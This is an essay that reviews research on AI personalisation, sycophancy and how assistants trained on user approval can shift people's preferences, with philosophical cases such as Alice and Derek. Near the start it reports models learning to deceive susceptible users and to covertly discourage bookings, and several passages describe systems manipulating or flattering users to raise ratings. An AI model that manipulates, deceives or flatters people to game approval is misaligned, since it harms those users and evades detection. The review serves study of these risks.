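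This matters for testing, because averages can hide harm to a small group. When 2% of users were susceptible, the trained model's scores on standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity were no different from the original model's. Adding safety examples did little to stop the behaviour, even when they made up 75% of the training data. Using another language model to remove harmful conversations from the data helped in some settings. In the booking setting, this filtering stopped the model from lying, but the model then learned to discourage people from booking, which is harder to detect.

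Most of this is evidence that a model can learn to exploit people's existing reactions, not that it can change their preferences. The susceptible users in the therapy setting already wanted encouragement. The smoking example is closer to evidence of changed preferences, but it measured what simulated users did within two turns. The experiments also didn't confirm that long horizons make influence worse. When Williams and colleagues trained over as many as ten turns, training became unstable and harmful behaviour didn't increase significantly.

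They expected the problem to be worse if each user had a separate model, because a model trained on one susceptible person's ratings wouldn't need to learn to recognise susceptible people. They made this prediction in a footnote and didn't test it.

Six months later, OpenAI withdrew the GPT-4o update described earlier, which was trained partly on users' ratings and flattered people. Later studies disagree about how much sycophancy comes from training on people's preferences. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) proves that this training increases sycophancy when sycophantic answers make up an unusually large share of a model's high-scoring answers. But *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) followed fully open models through every stage of training and concluded that sycophancy arises mainly before preference training, when models learn to predict text and imitate sample answers.

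Both could be right, because preference training can strengthen an existing tendency. *PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026) supports this with evidence from real people. The researchers trained models on ratings from the PRISM dataset, then had 530 of the original participants talk to them. On scales from 1 to 10, these models scored 0.50 higher for sycophancy and 0.63 higher for acting like a friend than models without this training. Participants gave higher ratings to conversations with more of either trait, even after the researchers controlled for length. These increases are far smaller than the changes Williams and colleagues produced in simulation, and they don't show that a model singled out susceptible people.

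### Do assistants change people's opinions?

Experiments with people provide more direct evidence that AI can change minds. *Reactive Writers* (2026) reports that in earlier experiments, writing assistants that favoured one side of an issue shifted both the opinions people expressed and what they believed afterwards. Because those assistants were biased from the start, the experiments show that suggestions can influence the person who accepts them, but not that an assistant that learns from someone will develop such a bias.

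A per-user model is more likely to learn to agree with its user. *Understanding and Supporting Online Discussion with Opinionated Chatbots* (2026) compared three chatbots in discussions with 83 people. Of the people who talked to a chatbot that always disagreed with them, 59% changed their opinion, compared with 33% for a chatbot that reinforced their opinion and 31% for a balanced one. Each group had fewer than 30 people, so these comparisons have margins of error of about 25 points, and the agreeable chatbot could still have had a substantial effect that the study did not detect.

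Agreement could also make people hold an opinion more firmly, which a count of changed opinions might not show. In the experiments by Cheng and colleagues described earlier, people became more convinced that they were right after a chatbot endorsed their behaviour. A system that learns to agree with the novelist about her slow middle may therefore preserve an opinion that an editor's criticism would have changed.

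### Changes over days and weeks

In *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*, Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026) studied both changes in preference straight after a conversation and changes that last for weeks, which are closer to what happened to the novelist. First, they randomly assigned people to discuss an emotional experience for five minutes with either a chatbot or a human stranger. Afterwards, 70.1% of those who had talked to the chatbot said they would choose a chatbot next time, compared with 45.5% of those who had talked to a person. The difference also appeared among people who had originally asked for a human.

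In a longer study with OpenAI, 981 people chatted with ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. The share who would choose to discuss personal issues with an AI rose from 25.4% to 31.9%, and the share who would choose a human fell from 82.1% to 76.5% (people could choose both).

The study had no group without a chatbot, so these overall changes could have other causes. But the researchers randomly assigned conversation topics, which allows a causal comparison between topics.

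| Assigned topic | Would choose AI, before | Would choose AI, after | Change in share who would choose a human |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personal | 31.6% | 43.2% | −10.3 points |
| Anything they liked | 24.9% | 34.4% | −5.4 points |
| Non-personal | 20.2% | 19.0% | −1.5 points |

The groups started from different levels, but the differences in choosing AI remained after the researchers adjusted for this. For choosing a human, only the difference between the personal and non-personal groups was significant. A month of personal conversations therefore changed what people said they wanted. The study relied on their own reports, so it is unknown whether they also confided less in other people. The final analysis included only 981 of the 2,539 people who enrolled, so the results may not apply to those who wouldn't chat every day.

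Part of the change may come from people learning what the chatbot can do. After the five-minute conversations, they rated it as more supportive than they had expected. Someone who tries a restaurant, likes it and goes back has also changed their preference, and few would call that manipulation.

However, people whose chatbot more often validated their feelings were also more likely to choose AI at the end. This correlation doesn't show that validation caused the choice, because people who were warming to the chatbot may have shared more feelings for it to validate. If validation does shift people toward choosing AI, a model trained on approval would tend to validate them more.

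Another trial suggests that agreeable chatbots can affect people's relationships. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) followed people through 12 sessions over three weeks and found the effect its title describes. Ratings of the chatbot would not record this change in how people experience other people.

### Does personalisation add to the effect?

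None of these results shows that a system has to learn about a person to change them. *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026) tested this in a randomised trial with 992 people, who discussed their relationships with a chatbot for 15 to 20 minutes a day over five days. The chatbot kept no information between sessions for one group, received a summary of the earlier conversations for another, and received a profile based on a long questionnaire for a third.

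In all three groups, people felt closer to the chatbot as the days passed and rated it as more competent and useful. Personalisation made no significant difference to any of these trends, which suggests that it added little over five days. Because everyone talked to a chatbot, the trial can't show how much of the increase came from the conversations and how much from answering the same questions every day.

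It had some smaller effects. After the first session, people with a personalised chatbot were less willing to follow its advice than those with the ordinary one. The group with conversation summaries had no earlier conversations to draw on at that point, so the instruction to personalise may by itself have put people off. The gap had narrowed considerably by the end. The amount of personal information people shared also grew slightly faster when their chatbot remembered past conversations. If that result holds up, remembering what people say could lead them to share more, which would give the system more to remember.

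Personalisation didn't always pull people towards the chatbot. After five days, those with the questionnaire-based version were more comfortable asking human experts for advice than those with the ordinary chatbot. Akbulut and colleagues suggest, but didn't test, that a chatbot which draws on a large file of facts feels more like a machine and so replaces people less easily.

Other studies they review had mixed results. In one large study of political persuasion, tailoring arguments to the person had a small effect compared with changing the model's size, training or rhetorical strategy. In a companionship trial, giving a chatbot access to past conversations had no effect on people's social or emotional health, but it made them see the chatbot more as a friend. Another study found that messages matched to people's psychological profiles were more persuasive than ordinary ones. On this evidence,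 the choice of model and repeated use probably matter more than personalisation in the short term.

### No long-term test of a per-user reward model

No published study seems to have followed real users while a per-user reward model kept learning from their reactions. The trial by Akbulut and colleagues updated a text summary each day but had no reward model that learned which answers each person approved of.

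In PRISM-X, Kirk and colleagues used ratings that people had given in 2023 to train a model with a separate vector for each person, and the same people returned to test it in 2025. They chose its first answer in 31.8% of trials, compared with 28.5% for a model trained on everyone's ratings together; random guessing would give 25%. After full conversations, they rated the personal version 1.46 points higher on a 100-point scale. This is evidence that a per-user model can still suit people two years later, though its advantage over a shared model was small.

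The study can't show whether a model that learns from one person changes what that person wants. Participants had a single session of about 52 minutes, split between this model and three others, and the model didn't update. When they saw the preferences they had written in 2023, 92% agreed that these still described them. This suggests that their preferences stayed stable over two years in which most of them used AI more often, but they hadn't spent those years with an assistant trained on their own reactions.

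Other tests of per-user learning leave out how the system's answers might change the person. Qu and colleagues had GPT-4o play the users when they tested their online method. Cai and colleagues used stored choices, which new answers cannot influence. *Online LLM Personalization from Pairwise Preferences Across Users* (2026) studies a chatbot that learns from each choice a user makes, but it represents each user's preferences as a fixed vector. Because those preferences cannot change, good results there don't show whether the method would change a real person's preferences.

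Simulated users who can change would be only a partial solution, because a simulation that can't predict which answer someone likes today is a poor guide to how a year of answers would change them. Kirk and colleagues had GPT-4o imitate individual participants, hold conversations with the same four models and rank them. It picked the participant's favourite model 32.3% of the time, not much better than the 25% expected from guessing. People's own ratings and rankings agreed on a favourite 68.8% of the time. The simulated conversations also developed differently from the real ones.

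According to *Long-term Measurements* (2026), controlled trials of people using AI typically last weeks. That was long enough to detect the shift towards AI for personal conversations, but a slow change like the novelist's might take many months.

A longer trial may not give a clearer answer, because small early differences can grow. In a simplified model, Li multiplies how strongly each answer affects the user's next request by how strongly each request affects the next answer. If the product is below 1, comparisons between two systems become more precise with more turns. If it is above 1, the random variation grows exponentially. Two people who start with the same tastes could then end up far apart because of one chance remark in the first week, and researchers would need many more people to separate the system's effect from luck.

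## When a person changes, which of their preferences should the system serve?

Even if researchers found out exactly why the novelist came to prefer gentle notes, her assistant would still have to choose between the gentle notes she wants now and the blunt ones she wanted in January. Carroll and colleagues give a smaller example of the same problem. Alice has health problems, so she asks her AI assistant to refuse any future request she makes for unhealthy food. Later, she tells it to disregard that and order her fast food.

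Philosophers have long argued about human versions of this case, and most of their answers roughly match one of the eight training objectives that Carroll and colleagues compare. The objectives differ mainly in whose view they use to score the system's behaviour.

### What she wants now

The simplest answer is to order the food. Alice is an adult, the dinner is hers, and she has asked for it.

Parfit (1984), in *Reasons and Persons*, gives a reason to think that present values have special authority. He compares them with beliefs. Someone can say that a claim is true although they used to deny it, but they can't sincerely say that it is true and that they don't believe it. In the same way, people can only act on the values they now think are right. Parfit borrows an example from the philosopher Thomas Nagel, about a young man who loves risk and strong emotions but expects that in twenty years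 he will value security and status. Parfit says it would be clearly irrational for the man to give both sets of values equal weight, because he now finds security and status worthless.

That argument is about what the young man should do, but an assistant acts for somebody else, so autonomy matters more. Parfit points out that we may think it wrong to override a person's present desires even when that would be best for them. On this view, the assistant can order the burger Alice wants even if it predicts that the burger will be bad for her.

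A present desire may last only a few hours. Parfit describes a common pattern, noticed by David Hume, in which people discount the near future more steeply than the distant future. In March, someone prefers a large reward in June to a small one in May. By the end of April, the small reward is so close that they prefer it, even if their values haven't changed. Alice may likewise prefer her health at noon, a burger at seven, and her health again by breakfast. A system that always follows her latest request will tend to serve the preferences she has when she is hungriest.

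Two of the eight objectives rely on the present view. Real-time reward, from the previous section, scores each moment by the view Alice has then, and myopic reward does the same but looks only one step ahead. Both can reward a system for making her easier to please. This isn't a good objection to respecting her choices, because the assistant can order the food because she asked for it without trying to change her so that she is satisfied more often. Respecting her choices limits how the assistant may treat her, and training for satisfaction turns that limit into a quantity to increase.

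A better objection is that an assistant that always does what Alice asks now can't give her the help she originally asked for. She expected to make this request later, so she wanted the assistant to refuse it.

### What she asked for earlier

In Homer's story, Odysseus has his crew tie him to the mast so that he can hear the Sirens without steering towards them. People now call such arrangements Ulysses contracts. Carroll and colleagues mention the economist Thomas Schelling's work on people who can't keep to their own plans and ask others to enforce them. An AI assistant could be good at enforcing such plans because it can commit to a plan more credibly than a person can, provided that its user can't switch it off.

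Parfit considers when such a commitment can be cancelled. Suppose you promise never to give him cigarettes, even if he begs. When he begs, you may reasonably refuse, because addiction clouds his judgement, as extreme stress, pain or temptation could. But Parfit says most of us believe that he can release you if nothing clouds his judgement, whatever the promise said. He compares this with a general who orders an attack at dawn and tells his troops to disregard any later contrary order. If the general then orders a retreat, they should retreat.

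So the words "any later request" don't settle Alice's case. The assistant has good reason to hold to her first instruction if she is exhausted and craving a burger at eleven at night, but it should let her cancel that instruction if her doctor has given her better news and she has thought about it for a week. Keswani and colleagues similarly advise following judgements that people have reconsidered.

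In Parfit's best-known example, nothing clouds anyone's judgement. A young nineteenth-century Russian will inherit vast estates in several years. He is a socialist and intends to give the land to the peasants, but he fears his ideals will fade. He signs a document that will give the land away automatically and that he can revoke only with his wife's consent, and he asks her to promise never to consent. He tells her his ideals are essential to him, and that if he loses them she should regard him as having ceased to exist. In middle age, he asks her to revoke the document. She may believe that he can't release her from her promise, because she made it to the young man, and her husband is now someone else in the sense that matters to her.

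This is a weak basis for holding Alice to her word. Wanting a burger isn't the loss of an ideal that made her who she was. Parfit also says the example is partly about the wife's own beliefs and emotions, since she loves the young man she married and feels loyal to him. An assistant has no comparable relationship with an earlier Alice, so it lacks that justification for defying the present Alice when she is thinking clearly.

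The Russian's document suggests a practical answer, which is to agree in advance on how to cancel. Alice could require a night's delay, or her sister's consent. A delay helps distinguish a craving from a change of mind, because most cravings pass. Since the assistant only refuses to place the order, Alice can still walk to the restaurant, so a mistaken refusal does her little harm. If the assistant controlled her money, the same refusal would be much harder to defend.

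The matching objective, initial reward, instead scores everything by the view Alice had at the start, for as long as the system runs. An assistant trained this way would keep refusing even after her doctor had told her to stop worrying. It could also have a reason to prevent her from changing. Carroll and colleagues illustrate this lock-in with a cooking game played by a person and a robot. The person at first cares about delivering plates, but comes to enjoy whichever task they do. A robot that serves the person's initial preference would stop them from putting an onion in a pot, even when the onion would raise the team's score, because they might start to like onions. Regular retraining may not help, since a person who has been kept in one state will report the preferences that go with it.

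A system that serves a person's initial preferences can also cause those preferences to change. Carroll and colleagues adapt an example from Parfit in which Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, even if it won't make him happy. He isn't pursuing it, though his assistant could motivate him to. If he became a poet, he would hate it. An assistant that serves his initial preferences gets him to become a poet and remain one, and he loses 10 points per step by the preferences he then holds.

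Parfit's original case is milder than Derek's, because Parfit's ambition fades, whereas achieving Derek's ambition destroys it. Between the ages of 7 and 24, Parfit most wanted to be a poet, and he wanted to be one even if he later stopped wanting it. He then lost the desire without deciding that poetry mattered any less. He asks whether the old desire gives him a reason to write poems now, and thinks most of us would find that hard to believe.

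### What she will approve of later

Alice might be grateful next year for tonight's refusal. People learn from experience, so it seems sensible to trust the judgment of the person who has lived through the consequences. Carroll and colleagues cite a proposal by the philosopher L. A. Paul and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein that a nudge is legitimate if people judge afterwards that it left them better off.

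A person's later preferences aren't always wiser, though. Parfit remarks that ideals are often lost, and that many poets choose worse and worse poems for successive editions of their selected works. He also argues that if Alice can foresee that a particular change of mind will be an improvement, she has in effect already changed her mind. A later preference then carries weight only because of the reasons for it.

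A person can also regret whichever option they choose, in which case hindsight favours neither. Pettigrew (2018), in *Choosing for Changing Selves*, describes Cheragh, who is deciding whether to write a novel. If she writes it, her literary standards will rise above what the novel can meet, and she will wish she hadn't bothered. If she doesn't, her standards will stay the same, and she will wish she had written it because it would have met them.

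Deborah, another of Pettigrew's characters, has a virus that would give a child she conceived now an extremely high chance of aggressive cancer at around forty. She can become pregnant now or wait three months until the risk has gone. She currently strongly prefers to have a child without that risk, but if she doesn't wait, she will probably love the child she has and prefer that child to any other. Her later approval, though sincere, wouldn't show that she was right not to wait.

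In both cases, the person's values change through ordinary life. Final reward, the objective that scores everything by the person's last view, gives a system an incentive to cause such changes. In Carroll and colleagues' second version of the Alice case, the assistant learns during training that soothing her health worries leads to more satisfaction than encouraging her to eat well, so it soothes her and supports her unhealthy eating. In the end she is truly satisfied, though she would have been horrified by this outcome when she first asked for help.

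In Derek's case, the system maximises final reward by pushing him into poetry and then stopping just before the end. He spends almost the whole period doing something he hates, but his old ambition returns by the end, so the period counts as good when judged by his final preferences.

A defender of hindsight could reply that Alice's later verdict should count only if the system didn't shape it. That condition is reasonable, but it requires a way to tell which influences disqualify a verdict, and Alice's approval alone doesn't show that.

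### All her selves together

Choosing one moment means ignoring the rest of Alice's life, so Pettigrew proposes to count them all. A person should choose using their current beliefs about the world and a weighted average of what their past, present and future selves value. Pettigrew treats himself as a collective made up of selves with different values, much as a committee is made up of members. If uᵢ(a) is the value that self i gives to option a, and wᵢ is that self's weight, then

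value of a = w₁u₁(a) + w₂u₂(a) + …, where the weights add up to 1

Suppose Alice's health-minded selves give a refusal 10 and a delivered burger 0, while her burger-loving selves give a refusal 0 and a burger 6. If the health-minded selves have a combined weight of w, the refusal is worth 10w and the burger 6(1 − w), so the assistant should refuse if w is above 37.5%.

The answer now depends on w, and the obvious ways of setting it give odd results. Another of Parfit's examples shows the problem with weighting all selves equally, including past ones. He imagines that he spends fifty years paying into a fund to save Venice, and that his strongest desires are for Venice to be saved and to help save it. Then he develops a new passion and stops caring about Venice. If strong desires count for more when they last longer, those fifty years could outweigh everything he wants in the few years he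 has left, and he would have to keep paying into the fund even though he doesn't want to save Venice and never will again.

Yet ignoring past selves while counting future ones needs a justification too, since both differ from the present self only in when they exist. In one of Pettigrew's cases, Fernando can sign a binding agreement to give 10% of his pension payments to effective charities after he retires. He wants to do this now, but expects that by then he would rather give the money to his children. He should sign if only his present values count, but not if the values of his retired selves count heavily.

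The scores also have to be on the same scale, but nobody can experience being two different versions of Alice to compare how much each one cares. If the burger-loving selves' score should have been 18 instead of 6, the health-minded selves would need 64% of the weight to justify a refusal. Carroll and colleagues add that a person who reconsiders the weights at each decision may make inconsistent plans. They also doubt that Alice's weights can be separated from her values, because how much she cares about her future selves is one of her current values.

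None of the eight objectives lets a designer set weights in this way, though the framework could express one that did. Real-time reward also adds up scores from different selves, but each self scores only its own moment, so the preferences of the Alice who asked for help don't count toward tonight's score. Any weighting that includes future selves has another problem, because the assistant can influence what those selves want. If it soothes Alice this month, it may create twenty years of Alices who love burgers, and the weighting would count their preferences too.

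Pettigrew asks how a person should choose for themselves. The freedom to set the weights may be an advantage there, since it lets people decide how much their past and future matter to them. An assistant could ask Alice for her weights, but only her present self can answer, and she may give different weights before dinner than after it.

### What she would want if she knew more

Perhaps the assistant should serve the Alice who would exist if she had the facts and thought clearly, rather than any of the actual Alices. The economist John Harsanyi distinguished the preferences people show from their true preferences, which they would have if they knew the relevant facts, reasoned carefully and were in a fit state to choose. In the philosopher Peter Railton's version, the standard is what a fully informed Alice would want the actual Alice to want. The difference matters because an informed Alice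 with perfect self-control could keep chocolate in the house and still advise the actual Alice not to. In 2004, the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed applying the idea to humanity as a whole. Under his proposal, called coherent extrapolated volition, an AI would act on what people would want if they knew more, thought faster and were more like the people they wished to be.

The matching objective is privileged reward, in which designers choose one view as correct and score everything by it. Carroll and colleagues don't object to this if the chosen view leads to good behaviour, but they think such a view is hard to find. Scoring by even a well-chosen view can push people away from it, as happened with Derek's ambition.

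*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) accepts informed preferences as a partial solution. Serving the preferences a person would have if better informed works when their current preference rests on a mistake. If Alice orders a smoothie because she thinks it is healthy, and it contains more sugar than a cola, the assistant serves her better by telling her. But some people change what they value without learning anything. If Alice comes to care more about pleasure and less about living to ninety, her new preferences are no better informed than her old ones, and no worse.

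A person may also have no settled preference for more information to uncover. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that people construct preferences from their values and reasons as the need arises. Alice values her health, but also pleasure and an easy evening. If she has never decided how to weigh these against each other, she could choose either way even with perfect information. Carroll and colleagues doubt that a person has a single true reward function.

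Even if a person has a true preference, her choices may not reveal it. Alice's order history could equally mean that she likes burgers and usually gets what she wants, or that she wants to avoid burgers and usually fails. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues cite a result that favoring simple explanations can't rule out even the absurd theory that people try to get what they least want. So a system has to assume something about the mistakes people make before it can correct for them.

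An assistant can avoid much of this by correcting one mistake at a time. It can tell Alice about the sugar in the smoothie and see whether she changes her order, so it doesn't need to work out what an ideal Alice would say. More ambitious theories also consider what Alice would want if she thought faster and were a better person. Correcting single mistakes leaves that out, but it gives designers much less room to attribute their own opinions to her.

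Some facts can't be passed on in this way. Paul (2015), in *What You Can't Expect When You're Expecting*, argues that it isn't rational to decide whether to have a child by imagining what it would be like, whichever way the decision goes. *Who are you?*, a later discussion of Paul's work, explains that Paul thinks some experiences teach people something they couldn't have known beforehand and also change their core preferences. If Alice were deciding whether to have a child, an assistant that tried to serve the informed Alice would need to know the preferences she would have as a mother. She doesn't have those preferences yet, and they would result from the decision the assistant was helping her make.

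*Expecting the Unexpected*, a reply to Paul, argues that similar experiences give partial knowledge of new ones, and that this is often enough to estimate how desirable they would be. Looking after a niece for a week gives some evidence about parenthood, even though it isn't the same experience. Paul's argument hardly applies to Alice's dinner, because she knows what it's like to eat burgers and salad. It matters for rare, life-changing decisions, where an assistant that has predicted thousands of dinners correctly may be no better than anyone else at predicting who Alice will become.

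### How the preference came about

The answers so far depend on when Alice holds a preference or how much she knows. Another approach is to ask where the preference came from. The philosopher Jon Elster's *Sour Grapes* (1983) takes its title from the fable of the fox who can't reach some grapes and decides that they are sour. Elster used the term "adaptive" for preferences that, like the fox's, change to fit what is available without the person intending it. Amartya Sen and Martha Nussbaum raised the same worry about people who learn to want little because they have been given little.

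Suppose Alice moves to an area where fast food is all she can afford, and after a year she no longer wants anything else. She prefers fast food now and will still prefer it later, and an assistant that starts learning about her now will record it as her initial preference. The only reason to doubt this preference is how she came to have it.

But history doesn't provide a simple test either, because adapting to circumstances is often wise. A runner who injures a knee and comes to love swimming has also adapted a preference to what is available, and few people would want an assistant to restore the desire to run marathons. To distinguish this runner from Alice, someone has to judge which circumstances are unfair and which adaptations are good for a person.

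People also try to change what they want. Pettigrew describes Giang, who values seriousness in everything and would like to value it slightly less. He believes he will if he spends more time with his friend Gail. It seems fine for an assistant to suggest an evening with Gail, because that would change his preferences in a direction he already endorses. Carroll and colleagues admit that their framework can't directly express this kind of preference about one's own preferences.

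A general formula can't decide which changes are legitimate either. In the earlier example, a recommender turned Bob into a conspiracy theorist. Carroll and colleagues use exactly the same numbers for Diana, who is tired and doesn't want her AI trainer to bother her, but will be glad of its nudges once she has exercised. Any objective that depends only on those numbers must treat the trainer and the recommender alike.

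Two objectives are meant to avoid the judgement by using what would have happened without the system. Natural-shift reward scores each step by the views the person would probably have held by then if the system had done nothing. Like Pettigrew's approach, it takes a weighted average, but it weights each set of views by its probability. Suppose that, without an assistant, Alice would have had a 70% chance of giving up on healthy eating by now. With the scores used earlier, the burger is worth 0.7 × 6 = 4.2 and the refusal 0.3 × 10 = 3, so the assistant orders the burger. This allows for change that the system didn't cause, but it also gives full credit to a change caused by the advertisements on her way home.

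Constrained real-time reward is stricter. The system must serve the person's present views without changing how those views would have developed without it. This rules out the soothing assistant, but also one that would help Alice keep a resolution she would otherwise have lost, which is what she wanted an assistant for. Neither objective aims to help people change for the better. Under natural-shift reward, the system still pushes Derek into poetry, because he would have kept his ambition without it.

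For Alice, it may be more useful to ask how the assistant changed her mind than whether it did. If it showed her new test results and she stopped worrying, she changed for a reason she can examine. If it chose soothing words because they raised her ratings, the method might well stop working once she knew about it. Asking how she changed won't settle every case, but it separates the doctor's good news from the second version of Carroll and colleagues' story, in which all the scores could be the same.

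### What a good assistant would do

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues conclude that preferences are the wrong target. One alternative is to serve Alice's interests, meaning what is good for her whether or not she wants it. That gives a clear answer if only her health matters, but it would justify refusing her burgers even if she had never asked for help. They propose instead that an AI system should meet the standards that suit its role, whether it is a general assistant or a tool with a narrower job. On this view, an assistant that agreed to help with Alice's diet has a reason to mention it, but a restaurant's ordering page does not.

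In their view, a good assistant doesn't assume that it knows what a person prefers, or that a preference from one setting applies in another. When a choice is hard, it helps the person make an informed decision and doesn't pretend to know which option is best. It recognises that someone's values can take priority over their immediate requests. It also lets those values change through exploration, reflection or choice, without manipulating them or keeping them fixed.

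Such an assistant would probably remind Alice what she had asked for and ask whether anything had changed. If she said she was just tired, it might suggest something quick that she would enjoy and that fitted her diet. If she said she had thought it over and wanted to drop the arrangement, it would accept that.

This proposal changes the purpose of a per-user model. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that people who compare answers for a shared model are mostly judging whether an answer meets a standard, such as being helpful or harmless, rather than reporting what they personally want. On this view, ordinary training already teaches standards for the assistant's role, even though they are called preferences. When Alice picks the answer she likes better, she isn't applying those standards, so a model trained only on her choices can lose them. It is safer to use a per-user model to learn about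 Alice, including the fact that she asked for refusals, and to let shared standards determine what the assistant does with that knowledge.

A fair objection is that the standards are vague where Alice's case is hard. Respecting her autonomy suggests ordering the burger, while respecting her deeper values may suggest refusing. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues don't claim to have a definitive list of standards, and they think society will have to decide. But their approach does offer a way to decide in advance and in public. Doctors and lawyers also face clients who change their minds, and their professions have rules for this that don't depend on a theory of the true self. An assistant's maker could publish a rule too, and people could argue about whether it is good. For example, if a user asks the assistant to refuse certain requests, it could keep refusing until the user cancels that instruction,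 with the cancellation taking effect after a night's delay.

### Acting only when every view agrees

If nobody can say which Alice is right, an assistant could do only what all of them would accept. Carroll and colleagues trace this idea to a later proposal of Pettigrew's about nudges. He thought that a person's approval afterwards could mislead, because the nudge might have produced it, and suggested that the person should approve both before and after. Carroll and colleagues extend this to everything a system does over time. A way of behaving, π, passes if

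expected score of π by view θ ≥ expected score of inaction by view θ, for every view θ the person could reach

Among the behaviours that pass, the system picks one that can't be made better by one view's standard without making it worse by another's. The system compares each view's scores only with other scores from the same view, so nobody has to put the scores of different Alices on one scale.

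The rule sometimes allows the assistant to help. For example, Taylor can't decide whether to become a cook or a teacher. Each future Taylor would prefer the career they ended up in, but both agree with the present Taylor that staying undecided is worst. The assistant may therefore encourage either career.

The rule doesn't allow the assistant to order Alice's burger, because inaction is better according to her health-minded view. It also doesn't allow the assistant to block the delivery app on her phone, because inaction is better according to this evening's view. The assistant might be able to order a grilled chicken wrap that is better than nothing according to both views. If no such dish exists, it has to do nothing, which is what Alice originally asked for. The choice of baseline has decided the case, even though the rule looks neutral between her views. If the assistant had been placing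 a weekly burger order for years, someone could argue that inaction meant letting the order continue.

The word "reach" makes the rule even more restrictive, because it covers every view that some behaviour of the system could produce, including views that only a manipulative system would produce. Suppose Alice would object to a meal only if the assistant spent a year frightening her about food. Under the rule, that possible objection would still block the meal tonight.

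Even unanimous agreement doesn't guarantee that the person will be content. In another of Carroll and colleagues' examples, Charlie drinks one unit of water a day, wants to drink two, and always falls one short of his target. The assistant can make him more anxious about dehydration, so that he aims for three and drinks two. The agreement rule permits this because Charlie would prefer the result to inaction under every view he could hold. But his score under the view he actually holds falls from −1 to −5, because he is more anxious and still misses his target.

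The table shows what each of the eight objectives favours in three of Carroll and colleagues' examples. In the clickbait example, ordinary news is the default.

| Objective | Bob and conspiracy content | Derek and poetry | News or clickbait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | Converts him | Leaves him alone | News until the last step |
| Myopic reward | Leaves him alone unless he already believes | Pushes him into it | Clickbait until he loses trust |
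| Initial reward | Keeps him as he started | Pushes him into it | Clickbait |
| Final reward | Converts him | Pushes him into it until the last step | News |
| Privileged reward | Depends on the chosen view | Depends on the chosen view | Depends on the chosen view |
| Natural-shift reward | Leaves him alone | Pushes him into it | Clickbait |
| Constrained real-time reward | Leaves him alone | Leaves him alone | News |
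| Agreement rule | Leaves him alone | Leaves him alone | News |

Across the five examples, including those of Diana and Charlie, six of the eight objectives led at least once to behaviour that Carroll and colleagues judged undesirable. The other two, constrained real-time reward and the agreement rule, avoided this mostly by choosing inaction or the default, the first in all five examples and the second in four. The researchers acknowledge that readers may judge the examples differently. Someone who admires Derek's ambition could say that leaving him alone also fails him.

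These are small, invented cases, so they show that each objective can fail but not how often it would. They also assume that the system knows every view a person could hold and how each action would change it, and real systems know far less. Carroll and colleagues conclude that all eight objectives either risk unwanted influence or are too cautious to be much use, and that no objective may be right in every setting. They are still cautiously optimistic, because people manage to help friends who change their minds without having a theory of which self to serve. A friend who had promised to keep Alice off fast food would probably tease her about it, ask whether she meant it, and give way if she did. Designers of an assistant that does something similar would have to decide which ways of changing Alice's mind are acceptable, because that can't be derived from any of the eight objectives.

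## What limits should personalisation have, and who should set them?

Alice and the designers of her assistant both have a claim to decide how it may treat her. So do lawmakers, if it treats millions of people the same way. Kirk, Vidgen and colleagues (2024), in *The Benefits, Risks and Bounds of Personalising the Alignment*, divide the decisions among users, designers and lawmakers. They begin with how personalisation might benefit or harm people.

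| | Possible benefits | Possible risks |
|---|---|---|
| For the individual | Faster work, more useful answers, respect for the person's values, more control over the system, companionship | The effort of giving feedback, dependence, reinforced biases, profiling, treating the system as human, loss of privacy |
| For society | Better access for people whom standard models serve badly, more viewpoints represented, wider participation in shaping AI, higher productivity | Unequal access, polarisation, malicious use, lost jobs, environmental costs |

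Many of these risks are benefits taken too far. The novelist may come to depend on an assistant because it is useful, and if it seems to understand her, she may tell it things she wouldn't want a company to know. So a limit that reduces a risk will often reduce a benefit too. Kirk and colleagues add that the effort of correcting the assistant could fall unevenly, since the people the default serves worst have the most to correct.

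The list of risks is based largely on research into social media, recommender systems and earlier language models, and it isn't ranked by likelihood or severity. Later experiments have confirmed some of the risks, such as reinforced biases, but others, such as polarisation, are still mostly predictions.

### Three tiers of limits

In Kirk and colleagues' scheme, legislatures and courts decide what no system may produce for anyone, such as child abuse material or incitement to genocide. Within the law, each company or developer community makes its own rules for behaviour that is legal but risky or disputed. One developer might let people adapt a model to tell "anti-woke" jokes or argue from the far left, while another allows only centrist politics. Within those rules, users decide the rest, such as the reading level, the style and what the system remembers.

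This works well for harmful content, but less well for the problems that come from learning about one person. Praising the slow middle of the novelist's book is legal, harms nobody else and looks like a matter of style, which the scheme leaves to her. Yet people who receive such endorsement become surer that they are right, and she can't limit an influence she hasn't noticed. A limit on flattery, or on changes the system causes in its user, has to apply to how the system learns, which only the company can see in detail. Kirk and colleagues acknowledge that profit can shape a company's rules, and a company that profits from engagement has a reason to set this limit too loosely.

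### Does a limit bring back the central choice?

Gârbacea argues against averaging people's preferences, but she supports only what she calls bounded personalisation. She sorts a system's behaviour mainly by whom it affects. Style, tone, length and level of expertise mostly affect the user, so the system may adapt them freely. Factual accuracy, safety-critical information and content that could harm other people must stay the same for everyone. Value-laden topics, emotionally charged conversations and vulnerable users fall in between. She would allow personalisation in these cases only if the user can see and control it and the system actively avoids reinforcing harmful patterns.

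Her limit is stricter than the law. A false answer about vaccines may be legal, but under her rule a model could not give one, whatever the user's profile contains.

An obvious objection is that somebody has to set this boundary. Kirk and colleagues criticise a "tyranny of the crowdworker", in which a few developers write the guidelines and often fewer than 100 people supply the feedback that shapes a model for everyone. If that is a reason to personalise, it is also a reason to distrust limits written by the same developers. Gârbacea argues that no way of merging preferences is neutral, and the same is true of restricting them.

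She answers a related objection, that people can't audit a system or hold it to account if it behaves differently for every user. She replies that a system can adapt its style while meeting the same standards of accuracy and safety. This shows that limits and personalisation are compatible, though the limits may still depend on contested values.

The objection is correct that someone still has to make some choices for everyone. Someone has to decide that no profile unlocks instructions for poisoning a neighbour, though people who disagree about almost everything else can agree on that. The default is also a central choice, because new users start with it and many people will never give enough feedback to move far from it. But personalisation makes the central choice much smaller, because each user can decide matters such as how blunt notes on a novel should be.

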